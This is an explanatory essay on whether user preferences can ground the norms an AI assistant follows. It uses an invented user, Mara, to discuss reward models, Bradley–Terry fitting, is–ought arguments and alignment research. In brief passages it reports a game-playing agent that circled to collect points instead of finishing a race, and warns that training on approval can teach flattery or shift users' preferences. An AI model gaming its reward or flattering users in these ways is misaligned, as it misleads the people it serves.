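# Whether User Preferences Can Justify the Norms an AI System Follows

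## What is the difference between what a user prefers and what ought to be done?

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Nobody has a formula for human values, so developers mostly work with preferences. People compare, rate or correct a system's answers, and training moves the system toward the answers they favour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and judge that it dominates the field's theory and practice. Personalised alignment applies it to one person at a time, so that an assistant behaves as its user would like.

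A record of preferences describes people, but a claim about how a system ought to treat them needs its own argument. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws a similar line between the technical part of the alignment problem, which is how to build a system that reliably follows a given set of values, and the normative part, which is what those values should be. He argues that having a system learn its values from people does not avoid the normative part, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, which data count, and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical.

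*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same as a surface preference.

### Mara's assistant

Mara, an invented user, has a sick father and can often get extra shifts at work. She asks her assistant how to spend her free days. When it offers two replies, she usually picks the one that urges her to take a shift over the one that urges her to visit her father. The assistant has learned this pattern and could now suggest the shift first every time.

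The same record could have several explanations. Mara may be ambitious and want a promotion, or she may owe money and need the pay. Her manager may punish staff who say no. Or she may have said yes for so long that she no longer considers refusing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that when people put career before relationships, the ranking "looks identical" whether it comes from inner ambition or social pressure.

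The difference between the histories matters once Mara's options change. Suppose her employer starts to offer paid leave for family illness. She will probably go and see her father if debt explains her choices, but she may well work anyway if ambition does. A system that has only her ranking has no basis for predicting which she will do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more generally that a model without people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

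### Preferences, values, norms and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Because it is subjective, a preference always belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that X is better than Y. Logicians usually write both as X ≻ Y, and both relations seem to obey the same structural rules; for instance, if X ranks above Y, then Y does not rank above X. A reader can't tell from the symbol alone whether a particular person prefers X or X is in fact better, so a writer can move from one claim to the other without stating the step.

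The word "preference" also covers more than one state of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the chooser's mental state, though most economists did not go that far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three current meanings: a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, and a judgment in its favour, all things considered. These can conflict in one person. Mara may choose the shift, dislike it, and believe that on balance she should have visited her father. Here "preference" means any ranking a person makes of one option above another, whether she shows it in a choice, states it or feels it.

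Mara's preferences also depend on what she is ranking. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth, shelter or a sculpture. Mara's recorded choices are between replies, so she might pick the one about shifts because it is shorter, or because the other makes her feel guilty, without having a settled view about the shifts themselves.

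The word "values" is ambiguous for a related reason. *Value and Valuation*, an encyclopedia article, separates two senses: a person's values may be the things she thinks good, or the things that actually are good. In *Value Judgments*, Singer (2010) states the first sense simply, as what a person regards as important. A descriptive value is a value in this first sense, something a person in fact cares about, reported without any claim that she is right to. Descriptive values usually last longer than preferences and help explain them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) treats a preference as dependent on the options as someone currently understands them, and values as criteria she uses in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Mara can value being a good daughter and still rank the shift first because the rent is due. That definition makes it easier to ask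 people about their values, but the criteria Mara uses are still a descriptive fact about her.

A norm is a standard for what ought to be done that someone can defend with reasons. This definition is narrower than a common one in social science. Edelman and colleagues introduce norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. In that sense, Mara's workplace may have a norm of never refusing a shift, which the staff all follow and expect of each other even if there is no good reason for it. In the narrower sense, the custom is a norm only if someone can defend it with reasons.

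The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in defining a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the one for which somebody acts. In the entry's example, a finance minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. If she acts because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it does not support the tax. Normative reasons can also be outweighed. Mara's debt counts in favour of the shift and her father's illness counts in favour of the visit, and what she ought to do depends on how the two weigh against each other. His illness counts even on days when it does not motivate her, so even a perfect log of her motives would not settle what she ought to do.

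### Evidence and ground

Two people can agree that Mara's preferences matter but disagree about how. One treats them as evidence, because her choices help an adviser find out what ought to be done, as a thermometer helps a doctor find out whether a patient has a fever. The other treats them as a ground, meaning that her preference for the shift is part of what makes it right to recommend it.

The two views differ on how to treat a preference once we learn how it arose. Suppose Mara says that she picked the shift replies out of habit and never thought about them. Someone who took her picks as evidence can discard them as poor evidence without changing their view. Someone who took them as a ground must either hold that the preference still counts, whatever its origin, or give a principle that separates preferences with authority from preferences without it.

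The most careful statement of the evidential view comes from welfare economics. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preferences in Welfare Economics* that getting what one prefers does not in itself make one's life better, but that preferences can still be evidence of what does. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out when a person's choices count as evidence on this account: she must have true beliefs about her options, be a competent judge of what is good for her, and be choosing for her own good.

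Mara could meet all of these conditions if she is ambitious. If she acts from habit, she probably fails the last, because her choice hardly aims at anything. If she takes the shift to pay for her father's care, she fails it for a more admirable reason, like the mildly hungry person in Hersch's example who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. The cases of debt and pressure are harder. If Mara knows her options and judges them well, she may be right that the shift is better for her, given what she owes or what her manager will do. Her choice is then good evidence about her best option within those limits, but no evidence that the limits are acceptable. An adviser who could help her renegotiate the debt would be wrong to treat her choice as a sign that she should keep its current terms.

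Hersch doubts that the account gives choices any special standing. To check whether the conditions hold, Hausman relies on platitudes about well-being, such as that enjoyment adds to it and illness reduces it. The same platitudes can also support using life-satisfaction surveys or measures of health, so the account gives no guidance on which measure to trust when they disagree. An assistant could easily face such a disagreement, since Mara's picks might favour the shift while her answers to a weekly question about how her life is going favour the visit. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that the evidential strategy does not yet fully solve the welfare economists' problem. These arguments concern only what is good for Mara, but what she ought to do also depends on her father's good.

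Some philosophers defend the idea that preferences are a ground. On desire-based theories of reasons, a fact is a reason for someone to act because it helps explain how the action would achieve something she desires. In the standard example, Ronnie loves to dance, so he has a reason to go to a party where there will be dancing. If such a theory is right, Mara's wish for a promotion helps create her reason to work, and an assistant that tracks her desires is tracking part of what makes the answer right. On value-based theories, the reason comes instead from something good about the goal itself.

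Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star propose that a reason to act is just evidence that one ought to act that way, so reliable evidence from Mara's choices could itself be a reason. But evidence that she ought to visit her father is different from what makes it true that she ought to, and a justification has to supply the latter. On either view, getting from the record of her choices to an "ought" requires a bridge premise, a normative claim added to the facts about preferences, such as "an assistant ought to recommend what its user would choose if her beliefs were true".

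### "Thin" and "thick"

Critics of preference-based alignment often say that preferences are "thin" and that systems need something "thick". They do not all mean the same thing.

The distinction between thin and thick concepts comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts such as good, wrong and ought evaluate with little or no description, while thick concepts such as cruel, selfish and courageous also describe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, calling an act selfish condemns it, but an act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. Williams called thick concepts "action-guiding" and "guided by the world" because they typically give someone a reason to act and the facts determine where they apply. If Mara's sister says that missing the visit was selfish, rather than just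 wrong, a listener learns what she thinks Mara was doing as well as that she disapproves.

Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's phrase "thick description", which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted. A thick description of an action includes its purpose and cultural meaning, but need not evaluate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* notes that a few writers apply "thin" to purely descriptive words like "red", against the prevailing usage.

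Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it leaves out information. A preference conveys only that one option is better, not why, whereas "honest" or "helpful" would give a system something to look for. Edelman and colleagues similarly object that preference orderings contain nothing about justification or social meaning. They criticize plain lists of written principles for a different reason, calling them theoretically thin because a list can contain plenty of description without resting on any account of what a value is.

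A third contrast concerns how much justification a value carries. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) summarises Edelman and colleagues, describing thin values as superficial, easy to personalise and with almost no justification for treating them as norms, while thick values have more. This contrast combines how much information we have about a value with how well it is justified, but these can differ. A full account of why Mara works on Sundays might include her manager's threats, her fear of losing hours and the custom among her colleagues, yet all this information would provide no justification. Williams's thick concepts don't guarantee justification either. "Lewd" is thick, but people who reject the sexual morality behind the word see no reason to accept the condemnation it expresses.

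From here on, "thin" and "thick" describe the information in a record, since that is the useful sense for judging AI systems. A thin representation records what a person ranks above what, but not why. A thick representation also records the reasons, social meaning and justification behind the ranking, as the person or her community would give them. Whether that justification is good is a separate question. "Thick concept" keeps Williams's meaning. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports a different use, the sociologist's "thick alignment", which means studying AI systems together with the incentives, power and meanings that surround their use.

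### What a system might be aligned with

Gabriel lists six possible targets for alignment and discusses them mainly for one person using one system, which is Mara's situation. The middle column below paraphrases Gabriel's definitions, and the last column applies them to her.

| Target | The system does what... | For Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | Told to "find extra shifts", it books every shift on offer, including overlapping ones |
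| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | It finds shifts she could actually work |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows she prefers | It urges the shift, because she usually picks that reply |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | It asks what she would choose if she knew how ill her father is |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | It weighs her income against her health, rest and family ties |
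| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It also considers what she owes her father |

Each item on the list corrects a problem with the one before it. Following instructions literally can produce results the user didn't want, as King Midas's wish did. Gabriel cites a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which a system trained to maximise its score circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Following the user's intentions fixes such cases. But people also form intentions in ignorance or to do harm, and a fast system will meet situations its user has no intentions about.

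Revealed preferences can guide an AI system using data it can observe, but Gabriel's doubts about authority are strongest here. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also learn to want less when they have little. Gabriel finds it "simply not clear" why such preferences should carry weight in deciding what an artificial agent ought to do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which starts from the same six options, reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment. There is still the question of what to add, and the rest of Gabriel's list contains three rival answers.

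Informed preferences are those a user would have without errors of fact or reasoning. Someone has to decide how to correct for those errors, so the system can no longer rely on observation alone. Informed preferences can also be harmful on David Hume's view, since a person can have all the facts, reason perfectly about means, and still aim to harm herself or others. Philosophers such as Kant and Derek Parfit hold that reason also rules out bad or worthless ends, such as a life spent counting blades of grass at the expense of health and friendships. Gabriel considers that idea of rationality too contested to rely on.

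People disagree less about interests, since most accept that health, security, education and close relationships are good for a person. But having an interest in something doesn't entitle a person to it. Someone might benefit from stealing and still be wrong to steal. Similarly, working the extra shift could be best for Mara even if she owes her father a visit instead, and even a complete description of her interests would leave out his.

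Only the last target has "ought" in its definition. Gabriel favours guiding principles of this kind, partly because they can let the user direct the system within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. But the definition leaves it to the individual or society to say what the system ought to do, and Gabriel accepts that in practice a system would align with beliefs about value, which are again descriptive values, and not with value itself. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to put into practice. A more pressing problem for justification is that beliefs conflict. Mara's family may believe that a daughter belongs at her father's bedside, and her colleagues that a decent worker never turns down a shift. The fact that people in her society hold these beliefs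 does not settle which one her assistant should act on. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could, on reflection, endorse as fair, instead of searching for the one true moral theory.

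## What does an AI system learn when it learns from a user?

Mara's assistant has a record of the replies she picked. To use that record, it needs a way to score replies she has never seen. Developers usually give it a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by predicting how strongly people will prefer them.

### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for much later work. They trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the task's score. A contractor watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better one. If the contractor rated them equal, each clip got half a vote, and if the contractor could not compare them, the researchers dropped the pair. A neural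 network learned from these judgements to score clips so that the preferred ones tended to score higher, and the researchers trained the system to produce high-scoring behaviour. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand.

Language assistants learn in much the same way, with written replies in place of clips. Developers ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people often find comparing easier and do it more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Many reward models pool the judgments of a large group. For personalised alignment, a developer can fit a separate model to each user's choices, as in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but need the same kind of data.

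People do not always pick the option they prefer, so fitting the scores requires a rule that links scores to choices. The most common rule in AI alignment, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its utility, a number for how much the person prefers it. For two replies, A and B, the rule becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

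U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two replies. The "rationality parameter", β, sets how closely the person's choices follow them. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the reply with the higher utility. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the usual basis for training reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes choices in this model as a noisy reflection of each option's underlying strength. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

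The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so we cannot tell from the scores whether Mara likes both replies or thinks both are poor. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

### Mara's ten picks

Suppose Mara chooses ten times between reply A, which urges the shift, and reply B, which urges the visit, and picks A eight times. Training looks for the gap that makes her picks most probable. It does this by minimising a penalty, −8 ln P − 2 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that she picks A. The penalty is 6.93 if the gap is 0, 6.49 if the gap is 3, and lowest, at 5.00, when P is exactly 0.8. With β = 1, this gives:

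U(A) − U(B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

That number depends on assumptions about how Mara makes mistakes. If β were 2, the gap would be half as large, because her picks determine only the product of β and the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is. On that assumption, the same ten picks give a gap of ln 5, or about 1.61. With only ten picks, a standard 95% interval for Mara's underlying rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which corresponds to a gap between roughly zero and 2.8. More picks would narrow the interval, but the developer could not use them to determine β.

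A system that always offers the higher-scoring reply will now urge the shift every time, although Mara chose the visit twice. Those two choices narrow the gap between the scores but don't change which reply scores higher.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work showing that fitting recovers the true scores when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which they often don't. One is that preferences can run in a circle. Mara might pick the shift over the visit for the money, the visit over a day's rest out of duty, and the rest over the shift because she is tired. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because each option would have to score higher than itself.

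The other problem arises when several people supply the data. If Mara's brother sometimes used her account, the eight picks for the shift and two for the visit could come from one person who leans toward work, or from two people, one who always picks the shift and one who always picks the visit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such a mixture, and that researchers need rankings of at least three replies. Giving each user a separate model helps, as long as only one person uses the account.

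Preference labels also depend on the circumstances in which people make them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people label under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Training on approval can therefore teach a system to flatter its users, or even to change what they prefer.

### Value plus pressure

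Mara's manager may punish staff who turn down shifts. Let v be how much more Mara values the shift than the visit, and p the added pressure from her manager to take the shift. If the two add up, we can infer from her choices that v + p = 1.39, but not how much of the total comes from each.

| Value (v) | Pressure (p) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | Mara wants the shift and feels no pressure |
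| 0.39 | 1.00 | She leans toward the shift, but pressure does most of the work |
| 0 | 1.39 | She has no preference of her own between them |
| −1.00 | 2.39 | She would rather see her father, but fears her manager |

Every row predicts that she picks the shift eight times in ten, as does any other pair of numbers that adds up to 1.39. A thousand more picks under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of the total, but no more information about how it divides between the two numbers. If the last row is correct, an assistant that urges her to take the shift adds to the pressure of the manager's threat.

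A change in conditions could help separate v from p. Suppose the manager goes on leave for a month, and Mara picks the shift only four times in ten during that time. If there is no pressure during the leave, v = ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, and p must be about 1.79 the rest of the time. But this calculation assumes that Mara stops worrying about her manager during the leave and that nothing else changes, such as her father's health. It also assumes that her wish to keep her job is a pressure on her and not one of her values. Someone who sees job security as part of what Mara wants would put the whole 1.39 under v, and her picks are consistent with either description.

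### Why observing more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. (This p is unrelated to the pressure in Mara's example.) Together, R and p produce her policy, π, which is what she does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer R and p from it.

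They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that Mara always picks the shift. She may want shifts and be good at getting what she wants, she may want nothing and pick the shift by reflex, or she may hate shifts and reliably choose whatever she likes least. Watching her in more situations does not help, because all these accounts predict the same choice in each of them. The argument already assumes an observer who can predict everything she does.

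Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, normally rescues learning from problems of this kind, but it does not rule out the silly accounts here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given planner and reward function. By that measure the silly accounts are among the simplest, because a short program can construct them from the behaviour alone. Reversing both the wants and the planner also turns any sensible account into its opposite with hardly any extra length. The account that we would accept as true is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim that the true account is longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but the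 result about reversed preferences does not depend on it.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. The Boltzmann rule includes the assumption that mistakes are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. But real mistakes are often systematic, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. For example, people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and the wording of a choice affects what they choose. Developers can build known biases into their models, but they may leave out important ones, and a system that tries to learn the biases from behaviour faces the original problem again.

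The theorem's milder cases matter more in practice than its strangest ones. Most of us would assume that people usually choose what they want, which rules out the Mara who hates every shift she picks. But that assumption doesn't help with the table above. A woman who would rather visit her father but works because she fears losing her job is responding sensibly to a threat, not making a mistake. To distinguish her from a woman who loves her work, we would also have to judge which influences count as her own.

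Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, treating the person's reward function as the "ought". But the reward function represents what Mara wants, so even a perfect copy of it would be a descriptive value and not yet a norm.

### What people click on and what they ask for

A developer who cannot read wishes from behaviour can ask people directly, but their answers may disagree with their behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found such a disagreement on Twitter. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them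 and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so someone who looked only at usage would conclude that users preferred the algorithm.

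Milli and colleagues tested ranking tweets by users' survey answers rather than their clicks, reordering each user's roughly twenty tweets according to what the user had asked for. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Some preferences for hearing from one's own side may therefore be ones that users hold on reflection, and not just impulses that an algorithm exploits.

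The researchers also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. The users had ranked the tied tweets equally, so the improvement came from a standard the researchers added.

The study is limited because half of each user's small pool came from the engagement algorithm, so friendly tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it covered only a single moment of each timeline. But it shows that a system can serve one kind of preference well and another badly, even for the same person reading the same tweets. The same could happen with Mara's assistant if she kept picking the shift replies while telling it she wanted fewer of them.

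### A system that learns values from a questionnaire

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ask about values because they expect these to hold across situations, while asking about single tweets or replies is of little use when a user brings a new problem. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as achievement, tradition, personal security and care for people close to oneself. In the theory, neighbouring values support each other and distant ones conflict, so no piece of advice can serve them all.

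Each user fills in a questionnaire with 57 items. Every item describes a person, and the user rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to her. The system averages her ratings for each value and adjusts them for her overall average. The resulting score, u, is positive for values that matter more to her than her average and negative for those that matter less. When she asks for advice, a language model rates how relevant each value is to her question, with r = 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies the two:

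s = u × r

It selects the two values with the highest scores and instructs the assistant to give advice that fits them. It also names up to two relevant values with negative scores, which the assistant should treat as less important.

Suppose Mara scores 0.9 on achievement, 1.4 on personal security and 0.6 on care for people close to her. She asks whether to take a shift or visit her father. The language model rates achievement and care as fully relevant and security as half relevant. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.9 for achievement, 0.7 for security and 0.6 for care. The assistant receives only the top two, so care is left out, although it is fully relevant and matters to Mara more than most things do. The study used a limit of two because steering its small models toward more values at once tended to weaken each effect and make the text less coherent. The instructions also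 require the assistant to recommend one side clearly and not to name the values, so Mara would get firm advice to work without being told which values led to it.

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and the speaker asks for advice. From 959 Americans who had completed the questionnaire, they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each value that could rank first. The main test paired every profile with 132 of the scenarios, which gave 20,064 replies for each way of personalising. Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The table shows how closely the order of values in the replies matched the order in the user's profile (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and how logical the replies were rated.

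| What the assistant had to work with | Match with profile | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus changes to the model's internal activity | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The selected values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

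Knowing a user's demographic group helped very little. Selecting a few relevant values worked better than supplying all 19. The methods ranked in the same order on Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the researchers compared the four that use only prompts. The method's replies matched the profiles of users who put care or tolerance first more closely than those of users who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because the underlying model already leans toward caring and cautious advice.

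Human readers noticed a smaller difference than you might expect from these numbers. When 51 people rated replies, the selected values scored 4.62 on a six-point scale, up from 4.44 in replies that used no profile. That test covered only the version that puts the selected values in the assistant's instructions, so the stronger methods might do better. Human raters also scored the logic of the version with extra training higher than the language model did, at 3.88 out of 5.

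More importantly for Mara, the researchers deliberately did not ask the people behind the profiles in the main test whether the advice was good or whether they agreed with it. They wanted to measure whether a reply expresses a user's priorities, and asking whether she likes it would mix in other qualities. A high score therefore means that the advice reflects what she cares about. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call Schwartz's values "descriptive" and not inherently good or bad. The formula is meant to produce advice that favours power for a user who ranks power first, without assessing whether the advice should favour it.

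They also acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial, and that one shared model decides which values a question raises, although different people may see different values in it. Mara, for example, might think her question is entirely about her father. They warn that the same profile could help anyone who wants to influence her, because advice that fits someone's values is probably more persuasive to them. They recommend informed consent that users can withdraw, and telling users when the system has tailored its advice to their values.

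### Would she give the same answer next week?

All of these methods treat a person's answers as fairly stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026) by asking participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session, in a new layout each time. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

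On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were more common when the choice was hard, with several considerations on each side. People who weighed more features or took longer to decide also changed more often, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the results. When the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

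A changed answer may correct the earlier one, or it may just be noise. Some participants came to rely on fewer features from session to session, perhaps because they were tired and cutting corners, or perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them. A system should arguably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they were reconsidering, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and call for data about people's reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes one way to collect such data, a "moral graph" of the values that people consider wiser in a given situation.

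The standard way of fitting a reward model also ignores the order of choices. If Mara picked the shift eight times, and then picked the visit twice after her father got worse, the gap is 1.39. It would be the same if she had picked the visit twice at the beginning and had since decided to put her career first. An assistant would need to notice changes like Mara's, but the study can't show how much people's views change over years or when the choice is real, because it covered only days and used hypothetical patients.

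### How "preference" becomes "value" in research

Researchers often fail to distinguish preferences from values, even though a choice leaves much open. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review 94 influential papers on value alignment. They report that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% base values on principles instead. About 91% do not specify whose values the system should follow.

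The sample probably exaggerates how dominant preferences are. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cites them. All four deal with training on human feedback or preferences, so researchers who approach values in some other way had less reason to cite them. Still, the collected papers are presented as being about values, and most of them do not explain the word.

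Some of the findings are also more reliable than others. At least two people annotated each paper, and they agreed 85.5% of the time on whether it treats values as preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time on whether its idea of values was "thin" or "thick". The headline figure that 66% of papers have a thin conception therefore deserves caution. The annotation guide defined "thin" as purely instrumental and calculating, and "thick" as descriptive and placed in a social context, so the question combined several contrasts.

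Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, find similar problems in 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025 that deal with how AI systems should behave in society. When their annotators labelled what behaviour each paper was trying to achieve, the most common label was "underspecified". The largest group, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising for preferences. These papers usually address people's values, morals and norms only indirectly, through ratings. Another 25 papers concern personalisation, and these also seldom rest on an explicit theory of what users value.

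The two researchers separate three terms that the papers often mix. They define values as broad priorities that people carry from one situation to another, norms (in the social-science sense) as expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, and morals as judgments of right and wrong. Mara's ten picks could reflect any of the three.

Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers who work only with general preferences not to call them "human values" unless they can justify translating preferences into values. They add that social science theories can clarify what values, norms and moral judgments are, but not which of them should govern what a system does.

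## Can an "ought" be derived from facts about preferences?

Suppose a developer solved every problem of measurement, so that Mara's assistant knew for certain that she prefers the extra shift to visiting her father. Someone would still have to decide what the assistant should do about it. The simplest argument for urging the shift has a single premise:

1. Mara prefers the shift to the visit.
2. Therefore, her assistant ought to promote the shift.

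An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. This one isn't valid. Someone could accept that Mara prefers the shift and still deny, without contradiction, that the assistant ought to promote it, perhaps because her father is dying, or because they think an assistant should lay out both options and stay neutral. The argument needs a bridge premise:

1. Mara prefers the shift to the visit.
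2. An assistant ought to promote whatever its user prefers.
3. Therefore, Mara's assistant ought to promote the shift.

Now the conclusion follows. But the bridge premise is a claim about how assistants ought to behave, and a log of Mara's choices could not contain it.

### Hume's gap and Prior's tea-drinkers

David Hume noticed this kind of step in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch to "ought" and "ought not" without explaining how the second kind of statement could follow from the first. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads the complaint as a point about logic, that a valid inference only brings out what is already in its premises. "God commands that I do X" does not imply that I ought to do X unless we add the premise that I ought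 to do what God commands. Mara's case has the same structure, with her preferences in place of God's commands.

The logician Arthur Prior at first defended Hume's claim, but in 1960 he offered counterexamples. One starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England and concludes that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference is valid because "A or B" follows from A whatever B is, and only the conclusion contains an "ought". Likewise, from the fact that Mara prefers the shift, it follows that either she prefers the shift or her assistant ought to promote it. But the assistant can't use this conclusion to establish a duty to promote the shift, because it would first have to learn that Mara does *not* prefer the shift, which contradicts the premise.

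Another of Prior's examples looks more promising. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too. Similarly, from Mara's preference for the shift alone, we can derive that if the assistant ought to promote whatever she prefers, it ought to promote the shift. But the "if" clause is the bridge premise, and we still need to know whether it is true.

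Pigden replies to Prior with a parallel example. If tea-drinking is common in England, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but nobody would think this fact about tea had taught us anything about hedgehogs. He calls a term in the conclusion of a valid inference vacuous if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type would leave the inference valid. He proves that if an inference is valid, any term that appears in its conclusion but not in its premises is vacuous.

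To prove this, suppose the conclusion of an inference contains a non-vacuous term F that does not appear in the premises. Because F is not vacuous, replacing it with some other term G would make the inference invalid, so the premises could be true while the new conclusion was false. The premises don't mention F, so they place no limits on what it means, and we can interpret it to mean the same as G. On that interpretation, the premises can be true while the original conclusion is false, so the original inference is also invalid.

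If we derive "ought to promote" from Mara's preferences alone, we could replace it with "ought not to promote" and the derivation would be just as good, so such an "ought" cannot guide an assistant.

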